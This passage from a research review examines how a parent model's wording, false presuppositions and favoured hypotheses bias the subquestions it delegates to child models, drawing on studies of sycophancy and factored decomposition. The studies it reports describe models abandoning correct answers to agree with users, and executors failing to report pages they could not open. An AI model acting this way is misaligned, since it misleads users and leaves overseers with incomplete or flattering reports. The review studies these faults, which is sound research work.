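The parent's influence can also help. Averaged over topics, a right suggestion led the models to correct a wrong answer 53% of the time, while a wrong suggestion made them abandon a correct answer about 20% of the time. Larger models were better at keeping their correct answers. A parent that is usually right could therefore improve its children's accuracy by stating its view, but their agreement would then be weaker evidence that the view is correct.

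A parent might hope to fix this by stating its view and telling the child to check it. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, separated the effect of asserting an answer from the effect of asking for verification. They gave multiple-choice questions in six African languages to seven open-weight models, most with about 8 billion parameters. In the 1,415 cases where a model had just answered correctly, a follow-up message in English named a wrong option. The message presented the option either as a candidate or as the correct answer, and either did or did not tell the model to verify the question independently. The models then chose the wrong option at these rates:

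| | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong option presented as a candidate | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Wrong option presented as correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Asserting the option raised the rate by 30.4 points on average, and asking for verification lowered it by 17.4. The request to verify lowered the rate a great deal when the message presented the option as only a candidate, but by less than 8 points when the message presented it as correct. Adding "Verify this independently" to "The 2019 repair failed" may therefore protect the child far less than a reader would expect.

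These were small models working in languages that such models often handle poorly. They were also reconsidering an answer, whereas a child in a fresh context has not given one yet. The results varied with seemingly minor details of phrasing. Across three sets of templates, the effect of assertion ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points. In one test of a single model in Twi, paraphrasing the follow-up cut the rate at which the model chose the wrong option from 70.8% to 4.2%.

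### False presuppositions

The bridge parent's question takes the failure for granted without asserting it. People often do this without meaning to. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, and found a false presupposition in 25% of them. For example, one user asked how power plants store current, but power plants don't store it. In a sample of 50 questions with false presuppositions, 22% wrongly assumed a connection between facts, usually a causal one. Language models of the time were moderately good at finding what a question presupposed but struggled to judge whether it was true.

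False presuppositions are probably less common in ordinary chatbot use. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found them in about 13% of 100 questions from real chatbot logs. They also tested several small open models and Gemini 3 Flash on such questions, and models given only the question rarely rejected the presupposition. Methods that make models check presuppositions before answering catch more of the false ones but also reject many true ones.

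The newest models do better but are still far from perfect. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. These rates don't isolate the effect of wording, because a model that accepts a false premise might also have endorsed it in reply to a neutral question.

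*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) compares five ways of putting the same claim to a model. It uses about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. The neutral version asks the model to verify the claim. The mild version says the claim "has come to my attention" and asks for more about it. The strong version calls the claim "widely accepted" and asks for further evidence. The other two ask for an article or a report confirming it. The paper uses "presupposition" more broadly than linguists do, since most of these prompts state the claim openly.

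Models that reason before answering failed to reject 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over all five versions. The table gives the percentage they did reject in four of those versions.

| Model, with reasoning on | Neutral | Mild | Strong | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 77.9 | 74.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 71.1 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
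| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 70.5 | 67.9 | 52.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 29.6 |

The models missed 15% to 21% of the false claims even when the question was neutral, so much of the headline failure rate comes from gaps in their knowledge. The strong wording added another 8 to 15 percentage points.

Strong wording also made the models more likely to accept true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed 80.3% of them when the question was neutral and 86.1% when the wording was strong. This gain nearly offset the loss on false claims, so its overall accuracy fell by only one point, from 81.2% to 80.2%. More of its wrong answers agreed with whoever wrote the question under strong wording, but a developer who measured only accuracy could easily conclude that wording hardly matters.

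The strong wording makes a child's agreement weaker evidence for the parent. If every failure to reject a false claim counts as acceptance, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts true claims about 5.0 times as often as false ones when the question is neutral, and 3.6 times as often with the strong wording. For GPT-OSS 20B, the ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.1 with the strong wording. It falls to 1.15 when the prompt is a demand for a report confirming the claim, which makes the child's agreement almost worthless as evidence.

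A parent also can't easily tell from the reply that something went wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 of the Reddit questions, half of which contained a false presupposition. The confidence of a model's answer distinguished the two halves little or no better than chance. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies that supported false claims, and the reasoning behind them. In 57% of these cases the model had expressed doubt while reasoning, which a parent that receives only the final answer would not see.

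A presupposition may also be harder to resist than the same falsehood stated openly. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked (2026)* tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts in several misleading forms. The model failed 18 times when the question presupposed the falsehood and 3 times when the prompt stated it as an explicit premise. This is only a hint, since it comes from one small model and 25 facts, but it fits the worry that a child will overlook whatever its question presupposes.

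### From users to parents

In all these experiments the asker is, or appears to be, a human user. Assistants learn to please users, so a child model might treat a question from another model differently. Seo and colleagues found that a wrong answer credited to ChatGPT lowered accuracy less than one credited to most other sources. However, a child usually receives its subquestion where a user's message would go and often cannot tell that a model wrote it, so it may well defer to the parent as it would to a user.

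The cues are also stronger than those in most subquestions. Few parents would write "I am convinced" or call a guess widely accepted. The mild wording that Sathyanathan and colleagues used is probably a closer match, and with it models rejected false claims less often, by 5 to 10 points. Even that wording implies that the asker has heard the claim somewhere, which a neutral subquestion would not.

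Real questions can also lead in less obvious ways. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) counted a health question as leading if it asked whether a particular drug would work for a condition, instead of asking which drug would be best. By that standard, about 23% of the messages that sought treatment advice from chatbots were leading. Two clinicians reviewed 75 leading messages, and both judged the proposed treatment inappropriate in 18. A parent that asks "Was it scour that made the repair fail?" leads in the same way, and also presupposes that the repair failed.

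In most of these experiments, however, the model had some information of its own about the subject. Seo and colleagues found that wrong suggestions were far more effective on difficult questions. In geography, models abandoned a correct answer 11% of the time on the easiest questions and 43% of the time on the hardest. A child with no records to search has even less information about a pier at Mill Lane, so it has little basis for rejecting what its parent's wording suggests.

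## How do a parent's honest mistakes get into the questions it writes?

In most experiments on wording, researchers wrote the loaded prompts, so the results give little idea of what a parent writes when nobody is trying to mislead the child. Stojanovska and colleagues had language models act as orchestrators and split simple factual requests into subquestions in their own words, then compared the subquestions with what the user had asked.

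### Delegating simple lookups

Each request was for several unrelated facts, which made it about as easy to split as a request can be. Some were for the release years of five books. Others were for the ages at which a year's Nobel laureates in one category won, the growth rates of four countries' economies in a given year, or the dates when four award-winning products went on sale.

Four models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Each worked in four set-ups:

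- No tools: the model answered from memory.
- Single agent: one model held the whole request and searched the web itself.
- Forced delegation: an orchestrator without web access had to send each item to an executor, a second copy of the same model that could search.
- Optional delegation: the orchestrator could answer an item from memory or send it to an executor.

Executors started in a fresh context, and the orchestrator saw only their final answers.

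Some of the facts dated from 2014 to 2021, so they could have appeared in all four models' training data. The rest dated from 2025 and 2026 and became available only after that data ended. The table shows the average share of correct answers across all models and collections.

| Set-up | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
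| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The single agent used search to make up for nearly all the knowledge it lacked, while both forms of delegation lost about ten points on recent facts. Forced delegation still beat the single agent in 10 of the 32 combinations of model, collection and period, but lost in 21.

### What orchestrators add to a question

The requests about books were for "the release year for each of the following" and listed five titles without saying that they were books. Stojanovska and colleagues had another model list every detail that an orchestrator's question added about a title. The most common additions were the medium (book, novel, film or song) and the author. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 named a medium in up to 98% of its questions about older books.

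The orchestrators had a good reason to add such details. Their instructions required each subproblem to be self-contained, and the title "The Night We Met" alone does not indicate what kind of work an executor should look for. The orchestrators usually resolved this kind of ambiguity themselves, which helped when they recognised the title. Naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* led an executor to the right book. But they often guessed when a title was unfamiliar.

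The next table shows how often the added medium was right. It covers the single agent's first web search about each book and, for forced delegation, the first question to an executor.

| Model | Single agent, older books | Single agent, new books | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, new books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 63% | 93% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
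| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 28% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | none added | 69% | 22% |

Some of the percentages may be based on few cases, because they leave out questions that named no medium and there were only 100 new books, but the direction is clear. Every author that an orchestrator added to a question about a new book was also wrong, although GPT-5, at least, named authors much less often for these books. Single agents guessed wrongly too, but they added less to their searches than orchestrators added to their questions.

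The user's own wording may have contributed to the mistake. People say that a song or film is released, but they usually say that a book is published. If "release year" nudged the orchestrators towards songs and films, the mistake began one level higher, in the user's question.

*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez and also a song by the band Lord Huron. GPT-5 asked its executor for the song's release year, and the executor correctly replied 2015. The question contained nothing false, so an executor checking for false presuppositions would have found none. Even a reviewer who compared the question with the user's request might have missed that GPT-5 had picked the wrong work, because the user had not said what kind of works the titles referred to.

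The executor had a better chance with *The Calamity Club*, the 2026 novel that GPT-5 mistook for a film, because the right book appeared three times in its search results. But the question asked for a film, so a novel would not have looked like an answer. The executor guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that as its final answer.

A mistaken belief does less harm if the parent leaves it out of the question. When delegation was optional, gpt-oss-120b answered from memory about *The Room on Rue Amélie* and got both the year (2021) and the author wrong. When it had to delegate, it got the correct year, 2018.

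### Why a single agent recovers more easily

The same wrong guess can do less damage when a single agent makes it. If the agent searches for a film called *The Calamity Club* and finds pages about a novel, it still has the user's request, which doesn't mention a film, so it can drop the word and search again. Delegation splits this information between two copies of the model. The executor sees the pages about the novel but has a question that asks for a film, while the orchestrator has the user's request but sees only the executor's reply, "1913".

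The results for gpt-oss-120b fit this explanation. When it named a medium for a new book, it was right 28% of the time as a single agent and 21% of the time under forced delegation. But it found the correct year for 85% of new books as a single agent and 62% under forced delegation. The comparison is rough because the single agent probably also made fewer such additions.

Orchestrators can also wrongly challenge a correct reply. The one that concluded "Subagent is wrong" was mistaken about the year. Orchestrators questioned or rejected about 3% of all replies, but challenged a correct one in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. More often they asked again, even when the first reply was right (6.4% of the time for older facts and 8.8% for newer ones). Asking again would not help much if the second question repeated the first one's mistake.

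When a parent words a subquestion wrongly, the greater danger once the reply comes back is probably that the parent accepts it too readily. An executor that looked up the wrong work returns a four-digit year, just like one that looked up the right work.

### How much of the loss comes from wording

The ten-point loss can't be attributed to wording alone, because delegation also went wrong in other ways. Executors were denied access on 17% of page visits under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation, compared with 13% for single agents. They often did not report the failure. On items where this happened, single agents still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. Orchestrators sometimes packed several titles into one question, and GPT-5's executors wasted more searches by nearly repeating earlier ones.

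The largest single loss was on economic growth in 2025, where GPT-5 scored 0.89 as a single agent and 0.35 under forced delegation. Mistaken identity explains little of this loss, because a country's name and a year leave little room for confusion. Telling executors to report pages they could not open raised GPT-5's score to 0.44 but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 0.73 to 0.64, so missing error reports aren't the full explanation either.

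The split by date does not isolate the effect of wording, because other faults can go unnoticed when the facts are familiar. If a page about a 2016 novel won't open, the executor may still answer from its training data, which wouldn't cover a novel from 2026. Trying the same questions without the added details would have isolated the effect, but Stojanovska and colleagues did not do this. They also always used the same model for the orchestrator and its executors. An executor from another developer might have been trained on different songs and films, which could have made it more or less likely to accept a wrong guess.

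*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a case that comes closer to isolating the parent's contribution, because only the parent changed. Two models in turn directed the same small executor, with 1.7 billion parameters, to find Hugh Montgomerie's paternal grandmother. DeepSeek-V4-Flash asked who his father was and then who the father's mother was, and got the right answer, Margaret Montgomerie. Qwen3-1.7B first asked for Hugh's mother instead. The executor correctly named Anne Livingstone, the parent then asked for her parents, and the final answer was Helenor Hay, which was wrong even though every lookup was accurate. This is one example, but in the paper's larger experiments, splitting the question also limited performance more than the executor's ability did.

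### Four ways a mistake enters a question

Honest mistakes reach a subquestion in at least four ways, and one question may contain several of them:

- Wrong entity: the question is about something other than what the parent needs to know about, such as the Mill Lane railway bridge.
- False premise: the question takes for granted something that the parent wrongly believes, such as that the repair failed.
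- Narrowed options: the question confines the child to causes, candidates or sources that leave out the right one. "Was it scour or poor concrete?" excludes a faulty bearing.
- Favoured hypothesis: the parent suspects one answer and asks questions that name it, or that only look for signs of it.

A parent can understand its task and still write questions about the wrong thing. *SAGE* (2026) analyses a system that matches an ambiguous word to a picture. The system writes a definition of the word, turns the definition into questions, and scores each picture against them. In one case, the definition correctly described facelift surgery, but all three questions asked about physically lifting an object. A picture of a helicopter scored 0.99 and one of an operating room scored 0.001. In another, the definition correctly identified the Milk River, a tributary of the Missouri, but a question asked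 for something "white or creamy", and a picture of a milk bottle outscored one of the river. A reviewer who read only the definitions would have approved both, because the errors arose when the system wrote the questions.

False premises often begin as answers to earlier questions. *THOR* (2026) gives the example of asking which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. If the first step mistakes somebody connected with the film for the author, the next question is about that person, and each later step fits the wrong person better. No single step looks faulty. The bridge parent could make the same mistake if it accepted scour as the cause and then asked another child, "How deep is the scour at the north pier?" The new question no longer mentions the repair, so the second child is even less likely to discover that the repair held. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis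 Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe this as a general weakness of model-based agents, which typically build on another agent's faulty output where a person might stop to question it.

People who split questions by hand can narrow the options too. Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, wrote subquestions for 50 questions from each of eight collections and gave them to older models, including GPT-3. Splitting the questions corrected more than 60% of the models' errors on the originals. Most of the remaining errors spread from a single subquestion. In one common pattern, the answer to the first subquestion left out some possible candidates, and if the right one was missing, no later step could recover it. The child makes the omission in such cases, but the parent passes it on by writing its next question about the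 incomplete list. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) finds the same fault in current research agents, some of which search in a sensible place but consider too few candidates there.

A parent can also narrow the choice of sources. Stojanovska and colleagues observed an orchestrator that told its executor to get a growth rate from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors from the page. The executor did not report the block, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

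Removing every added detail would cause a different failure. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), by Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, language models build software agents for a business. In one version, an orchestrator interviews the customer and a coding subagent sees only the orchestrator's written instructions. The exact names of the input and output fields went missing in about 10% of builds, though the strongest models did not have this problem. A parent therefore has to judge which details the child needs, and it can include too many or too few.

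### Where a favoured hypothesis comes from

Many hypotheses come from the parent's memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each web search by an agent first appeared. For every model tested, more than half of the searches started from something the model had produced in its own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% among later searches. When the agents retrieved a document that supported the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time.

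Searching for support can even lead a model away from a correct guess. In one of that paper's tests, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly from memory alone, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. When they then searched a collection from which the researchers had removed all supporting documents, their average fell to 6.2%.

A parent's conclusions can also depend on what it reads first. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents a page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one supporting neither. Nine of the ten models were significantly more likely to give the wrong answer, by 8 to 66 percentage points, when the document supporting it was listed before the one supporting the right answer. The result for the tenth was uncertain because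 too many replies were missing. A parent that misread the bridge records might have reached a different conclusion if it had opened the files in another order.

### Choosing questions that suit the hypothesis

Once a parent suspects an answer, it may look mainly for confirmation. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and letting them test other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers rising by two" might test 8-10-12, hear yes, and would keep the guess, although the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Testing 1-2-3 would have disproved the guess, because that set breaks the suspected rule but still gets a yes.

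In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this game with language models, none newer than 2025. Each model was given a starting set of numbers and had 45 turns to find the rule. On every turn it stated its guess and proposed three numbers to test. They tested eleven configurations, counting three Qwen models twice, once with reasoning and once without.

All eleven model configurations preferred tests that fitted their current guess. For every such test, they proposed 0.14 to 0.72 tests that contradicted it, so the most one-sided configuration tested against its guess only about once in eight turns. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those that tested against their guesses more often tended to do better. Two prompts borrowed from psychology raised the average success rate of the six reasoning configurations from 42% to 56%, but had mixed results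 for the other five. One of these prompts was an instruction to try something opposite to the last test.

Testing cases that fit a guess can still disprove it when the true rule is narrower than the guess, so this isn't always a mistake. The habit also doesn't explain most of the difference between good and bad players. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen models found the rule more often, even though they less often tested cases that didn't fit their guesses.

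The bridge parent would show the same habit if it asked about cracks, settlement and weak concrete but never asked whether an inspector had found the pier sound. This habit biases the choice of subquestions, and it also affects their wording, because a question that tests a hypothesis usually names it.

### What a wrong guess does to a search

Xiao and Yu also measured the effect of adding a wrong guess to a question. They wrote small collections of fictional documents so that no model could know the answers beforehand. One question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time named the right author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later documents named Maren Corvane. The agent could search or open documents up to eight times in total. In some runs the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

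That is a mild suggestion with an explicit request for a check. It did not detectably change the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, but it made six other models less accurate. The table shows how much accuracy those six lost, and how often they found and opened at least one document that supported the right author, first without the guess and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found a contrary document | Opened one |
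|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% |

The guess misled different models at different stages. It changed how the two GPT models searched. The wrong author's name appeared in 14% of Luna's searches without the guess and 79% with it, and most of the searches with the guess returned pages that mainly supported it. Qwen3-Next still found most of the documents that contradicted the guess but opened far fewer of them than it did without the guess. GLM-5 and Haiku found and opened nearly as many as before but still gave wrong answers, and MiniMax did much the same. When MiniMax had opened a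 document naming the right author, it still gave the wrong one 45% of the time with the guess, compared with 23% without it.

These searches are probably the closest measured equivalent to the subquestions written by a parent that already has a hypothesis. If Luna wrote subquestions the same way, about four in five would name the suspect. But Xiao and Yu's search tool matched keywords, so a query containing "Maren Corvane" favoured documents about her. The results also can't show how much Luna was looking for support and how much it was just repeating a name from the question. A child that understands the question might return more balanced evidence than a keyword search, or it might take the name as a hint.

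The remedy also depends on the stage. Instructing models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 to 40 points for Luna, Sol, Qwen3-Next and GLM-5. With the same instruction, MiniMax opened contrary documents more often, but its accuracy fell by another 10.5 points.

A correct guess in the question raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna, the model that a wrong guess hurt most. Asking the agents to state their own hypothesis before searching had smaller and less consistent effects. This might mean models rely more on a guess in the question than on one they make themselves. But the agents' own guesses about fictional people also differ in content from the ones the researchers supplied, so the comparison doesn't show whether this is true.

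A parent may also keep asking about a hypothesis after it stops being productive. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten search steps that led nowhere. Qwen3-Next switched to a more useful line of search in every run with no earlier record, in 87% of runs after an equally long record of neutral searches, and in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models showed a smaller effect of 4 to 17 points, and MiniMax showed none. Attributing the earlier work to a previous assistant made no detectable difference, so a child that receives its parent's notes may continue down the same dead end.

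## Does answering each subquestion in a fresh context keep the parent's bias out?

When Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to a question, the same model read the guess and ran the search. A decomposition tree can separate these jobs by giving the search to a child in a fresh context. In 2023 a team of researchers, almost all from Anthropic, tested how well this protects against bias.

### The 2023 experiment

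Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways for a model to reason before it answers:

- Chain of thought: the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes subquestions and answers them in turn, all in one context, and then answers the original question.
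- Factored decomposition: the model writes subquestions, copies of it answer each one in a fresh context, and a final call combines the answers.

They wanted faithful reasoning, which reflects what actually led the model to its answer. If a model follows a user's hint and then writes an argument that never mentions the hint, anyone checking the argument will miss the real cause of the answer.

The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections. HotpotQA questions combine several facts, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. StrategyQA questions need steps that the question doesn't spell out. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. In the suggested-answer test, the user said they thought a wrong choice was correct, then added "but I'm curious to hear what you think". The table gives average accuracy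 without the suggestion, how many points it fell with the suggestion, and the resulting accuracy. In the first row, the model saw worked examples and answered without writing any reasoning.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 79.7% | 16.6 | 63.1% |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 | 64.7% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 29.1 | 56.5% |
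| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 9.2 | 72.6% |

Splitting the question did not help by itself. Chain-of-thought decomposition lost more than either plain chain of thought or answering directly. The loss shrank only when copies in fresh contexts answered the subquestions. Isolation is the main difference between the two decomposition methods, but their instructions also differed somewhat, so it may not explain the whole 19.9-point gap.

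Isolation lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought, and by between 3.4 and 5.3 points on each collection. By these figures, factored decomposition would be more accurate overall only if users suggested a wrong answer to more than about 35% of questions and made no suggestion on the rest. Poor wording probably caused some of the loss. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that lacked the context needed to answer them, then asked them again without fixing them.

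Factored decomposition's advantage also did not appear with every bias. In another test, "A" was the correct choice in all the worked examples, which might teach a model to pick "A" whatever the question. Chain of thought lost 1.2 points and chain-of-thought decomposition lost 2.8, while factored decomposition gained 2.1, which the researchers attributed to noise. There was little bias for the reasoning methods to remove in this test.

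### Where did the remaining 9.2 points come from?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected that answering each subquestion in a fresh context would weaken a bias "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". They found no mention in the model's reasoning that an answer had been suggested, but a subquestion can favour an answer without mentioning the suggestion. The prompts in their appendix show what each stage received.

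| Stage | What it received | Did it see the suggestion? |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The question, the choices and, later, the children's answers | Yes |
| Answering a subquestion | The subquestion, fixed instructions and examples | Only if the subquestion carried it |
| Recomposition | The question, the choices, and all subquestions with their answers | Probably |

The decomposer had the suggestion in its context when it chose the subquestions. After each round of answers, it rewrote the remaining subquestions and decided whether to stop. It could have left out a subquestion that would have exposed the wrong choice, or stopped before asking it.

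The decomposer could also have passed the bias on through the wording of its subquestions. It was instructed to make every subquestion self-contained and to quote passages from the original in full. If it had followed this too literally, it would have copied the user's suggestion into a subquestion. The researchers found no subquestions that mentioned the suggestion, so any influence through wording was probably less obvious.

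One of the paper's samples, which contains no suggestion, shows how wording can mislead a child. The question was when to watch out for vampires, and one choice was that nobody needs to because vampires aren't real. A child confirmed that vampires don't exist, which settled the matter. The decomposer then told another child that vampires do not exist, are active at night and respond to the moon, but still asked when to watch out for them, which presupposed that there was such a time. The child replied "During a new moon", and the recomposer chose "in dark places".

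The recomposer's prompt included the original question again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues don't state whether that copy contained the suggestion. It probably did, because they added the suggestion to the user's message and acknowledged that the final step could still ignore answers that didn't fit the model's biases. The instructions said that the children's answers were correct and that the recomposer should defer to them.

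In a separate test without a suggestion, the researchers put a mistake into one step of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. They judged that more than two-thirds of the altered samples, across all the methods, should almost certainly have led to a different final answer. The answer changed only 33.6% of the time with factored decomposition and 9.6% of the time with chain of thought.

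A recomposer that saw the suggestion could therefore account for all 9.2 points, even if every subquestion was worded neutrally. The model lost 16.6 points when it saw the suggestion and answered directly, so a recomposer that relied only partly on its children's answers might well lose half as many. But biased wording could also have caused most of the loss. The experiment measured only the combined effect of all three routes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

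A further test in the appendix suggests that a newer model could let more bias through if it writes clearer subquestions. The user began by describing their own opinions, then asked a related question about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree with them about half the time. The tested model disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition, 4.7% with chain of thought and 5.2% with chain-of-thought decomposition. The researchers did not count the higher rate as a success for isolation. The model openly tried to answer according to the user's views, and they thought it failed more often under factored decomposition because it worded its subquestions too badly for the children to work those views out.

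The experiment used only one model, a 2023 version of Claude. For each reply, the researchers drew five samples and kept the one that a second model, trained on human preferences, scored highest. This selection may have favoured replies that agreed with the user. The HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions also had only two choices, so a wrong suggestion was always the only alternative to the right answer, which probably skewed the size of the effect.

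### Newer tests of isolation

In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) rebuilt factored decomposition for three newer open-weight models. They used 100 questions that invite social stereotypes. In one, the model has to choose which of two women on a conference panel knew her material, and one of the women uses a wheelchair. They edited one detail at a time and measured how much each edit changed the answer. They then correlated the size of each effect with how often that detail appeared as a reason in the model's explanations, so a higher correlation means more faithful explanations.

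| Model | No decomposition | Factored decomposition | Details removed, then factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.801 |

Factored decomposition improved all three scores, but by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. It did not reduce the number of hidden influences (details that strongly affected the answer but that the explanations seldom credited) on Qwen3.5-27B. Luo and colleagues point out that the model still sees the whole question when it chooses its subquestions, so hidden influences can enter at that step.

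The last column gives some support to this account. After a first round of factored decomposition, another model deleted every detail that the first model's explanation hadn't credited, and the process ran again on the shortened question. All three scores rose further, as we would expect if the influences had been entering through the parent. But the estimates again overlap, and the deletions hid the details from the recomposer as well as the decomposer. The scores measure how faithful the explanations are, so they also don't show whether a newer model would lose fewer than 9.2 points to a wrong suggestion.

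In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models had to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and some instructions told them to ignore the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1 never stated either in the prompts it then sent to its copy, but 33% of those prompts contained a gendered pronoun, as did 78% of Qwen's. Through these pronouns, the parent still passed the person's gender to the child despite instructions to ignore it.

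The researchers also tested how a parent uses an answer from a child that received a clean question. They used 60 disputes between a user and someone else, such as a disagreement with a roommate about washing up. They wrote the child's prompt themselves and replaced "me" and "them" with random letters, so the prompt didn't show which party was the user. The parent, which had that information, then read the child's verdict and gave its own. GPT-4.1 adopted the child's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. The final answers still favoured the user, though much less than when the models answered without a child.

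A biased recomposer can therefore distort the result even when the subquestion is clean. This may depend on the kind of bias, because no significant bias remained in the decisions about race and gender when the same models received a clean verdict. In those experiments the child also answered the whole question, so the parent could do little except accept or reject its verdict. A recomposer that combines five partial answers has more opportunity to favour one side.

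### An experiment that would separate the routes

To measure the effect of wording, an experimenter would have to switch the bias on and off separately in the choice of subquestions, their wording and the recomposer. One way to do this has four steps:

1. Have a decomposer split each question twice in separate contexts, once with the question alone and once with a wrong suggestion added. This gives a clean and a biased choice of subquestions.
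2. Reduce every subquestion to a neutral note of the information it asks for, such as "Mill Lane bridge, condition of the 2019 repair". Two copies of a model then turn each note back into a question. One copy has seen the suggestion and the other has not.
3. Send each version to children in fresh contexts, several times.
4. Pass the answers to two recomposers, one that sees the suggestion and one that never does.

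Two choices of subquestions, two wordings and two recomposers make eight conditions. Both wordings come from the same notes, so they should call for the same information, but people would still have to check this. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) used hand-checked decompositions so that faulty ones would not distort its comparisons. When a model generated 120 decompositions instead, only 103 passed inspection. A 14% error rate could easily hide an effect of a few points.

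Two versions of a question can reasonably be called a match if the same facts would fully answer both, allowing the child to correct a false premise. In *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" and "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" pass this test, because the fact that the seeds go through the body harmlessly answers the first and corrects the second. Another pair in the paper, "Where did fortune cookies originate?" and "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?", is a worse match because the second also asks for a province. If the answers differ, the cause might be what the question asks rather than how it is worded.

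Deleting phrases like "the user thinks" would not make a biased wording neutral. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models frequently move towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's belief. Telling a recomposer to ignore a suggestion it has seen would not make it unbiased either. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to favour the user, it became biased against the user.

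The recomposer also reads the subquestions, which can influence it directly. In *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*, Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023) tested a model on questions about images, with and without helpful subquestions written by people. Accuracy rose from 79.0% without subquestions to 83.3% with the subquestions alone, and to 88.6% when their correct answers were included, so almost half the gain came from the subquestions alone. To measure only the effect on the children, the experimenter should show both recomposers the neutral wording next to each answer, whichever wording the child received.

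The list of subquestions also has to stay fixed once the children start answering. In the 2023 experiment, the decomposer revised its list as answers came in, so biased wording in one round could change which subquestions it chose in the next. A separate run with revisions could measure that effect.

It would also help to record how often the final answer matches the suggestion, as well as how often it is wrong. A suggestion might distract a decomposer into writing worse subquestions, and the resulting errors would not all favour the suggested choice.

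### Dividing the loss between the routes

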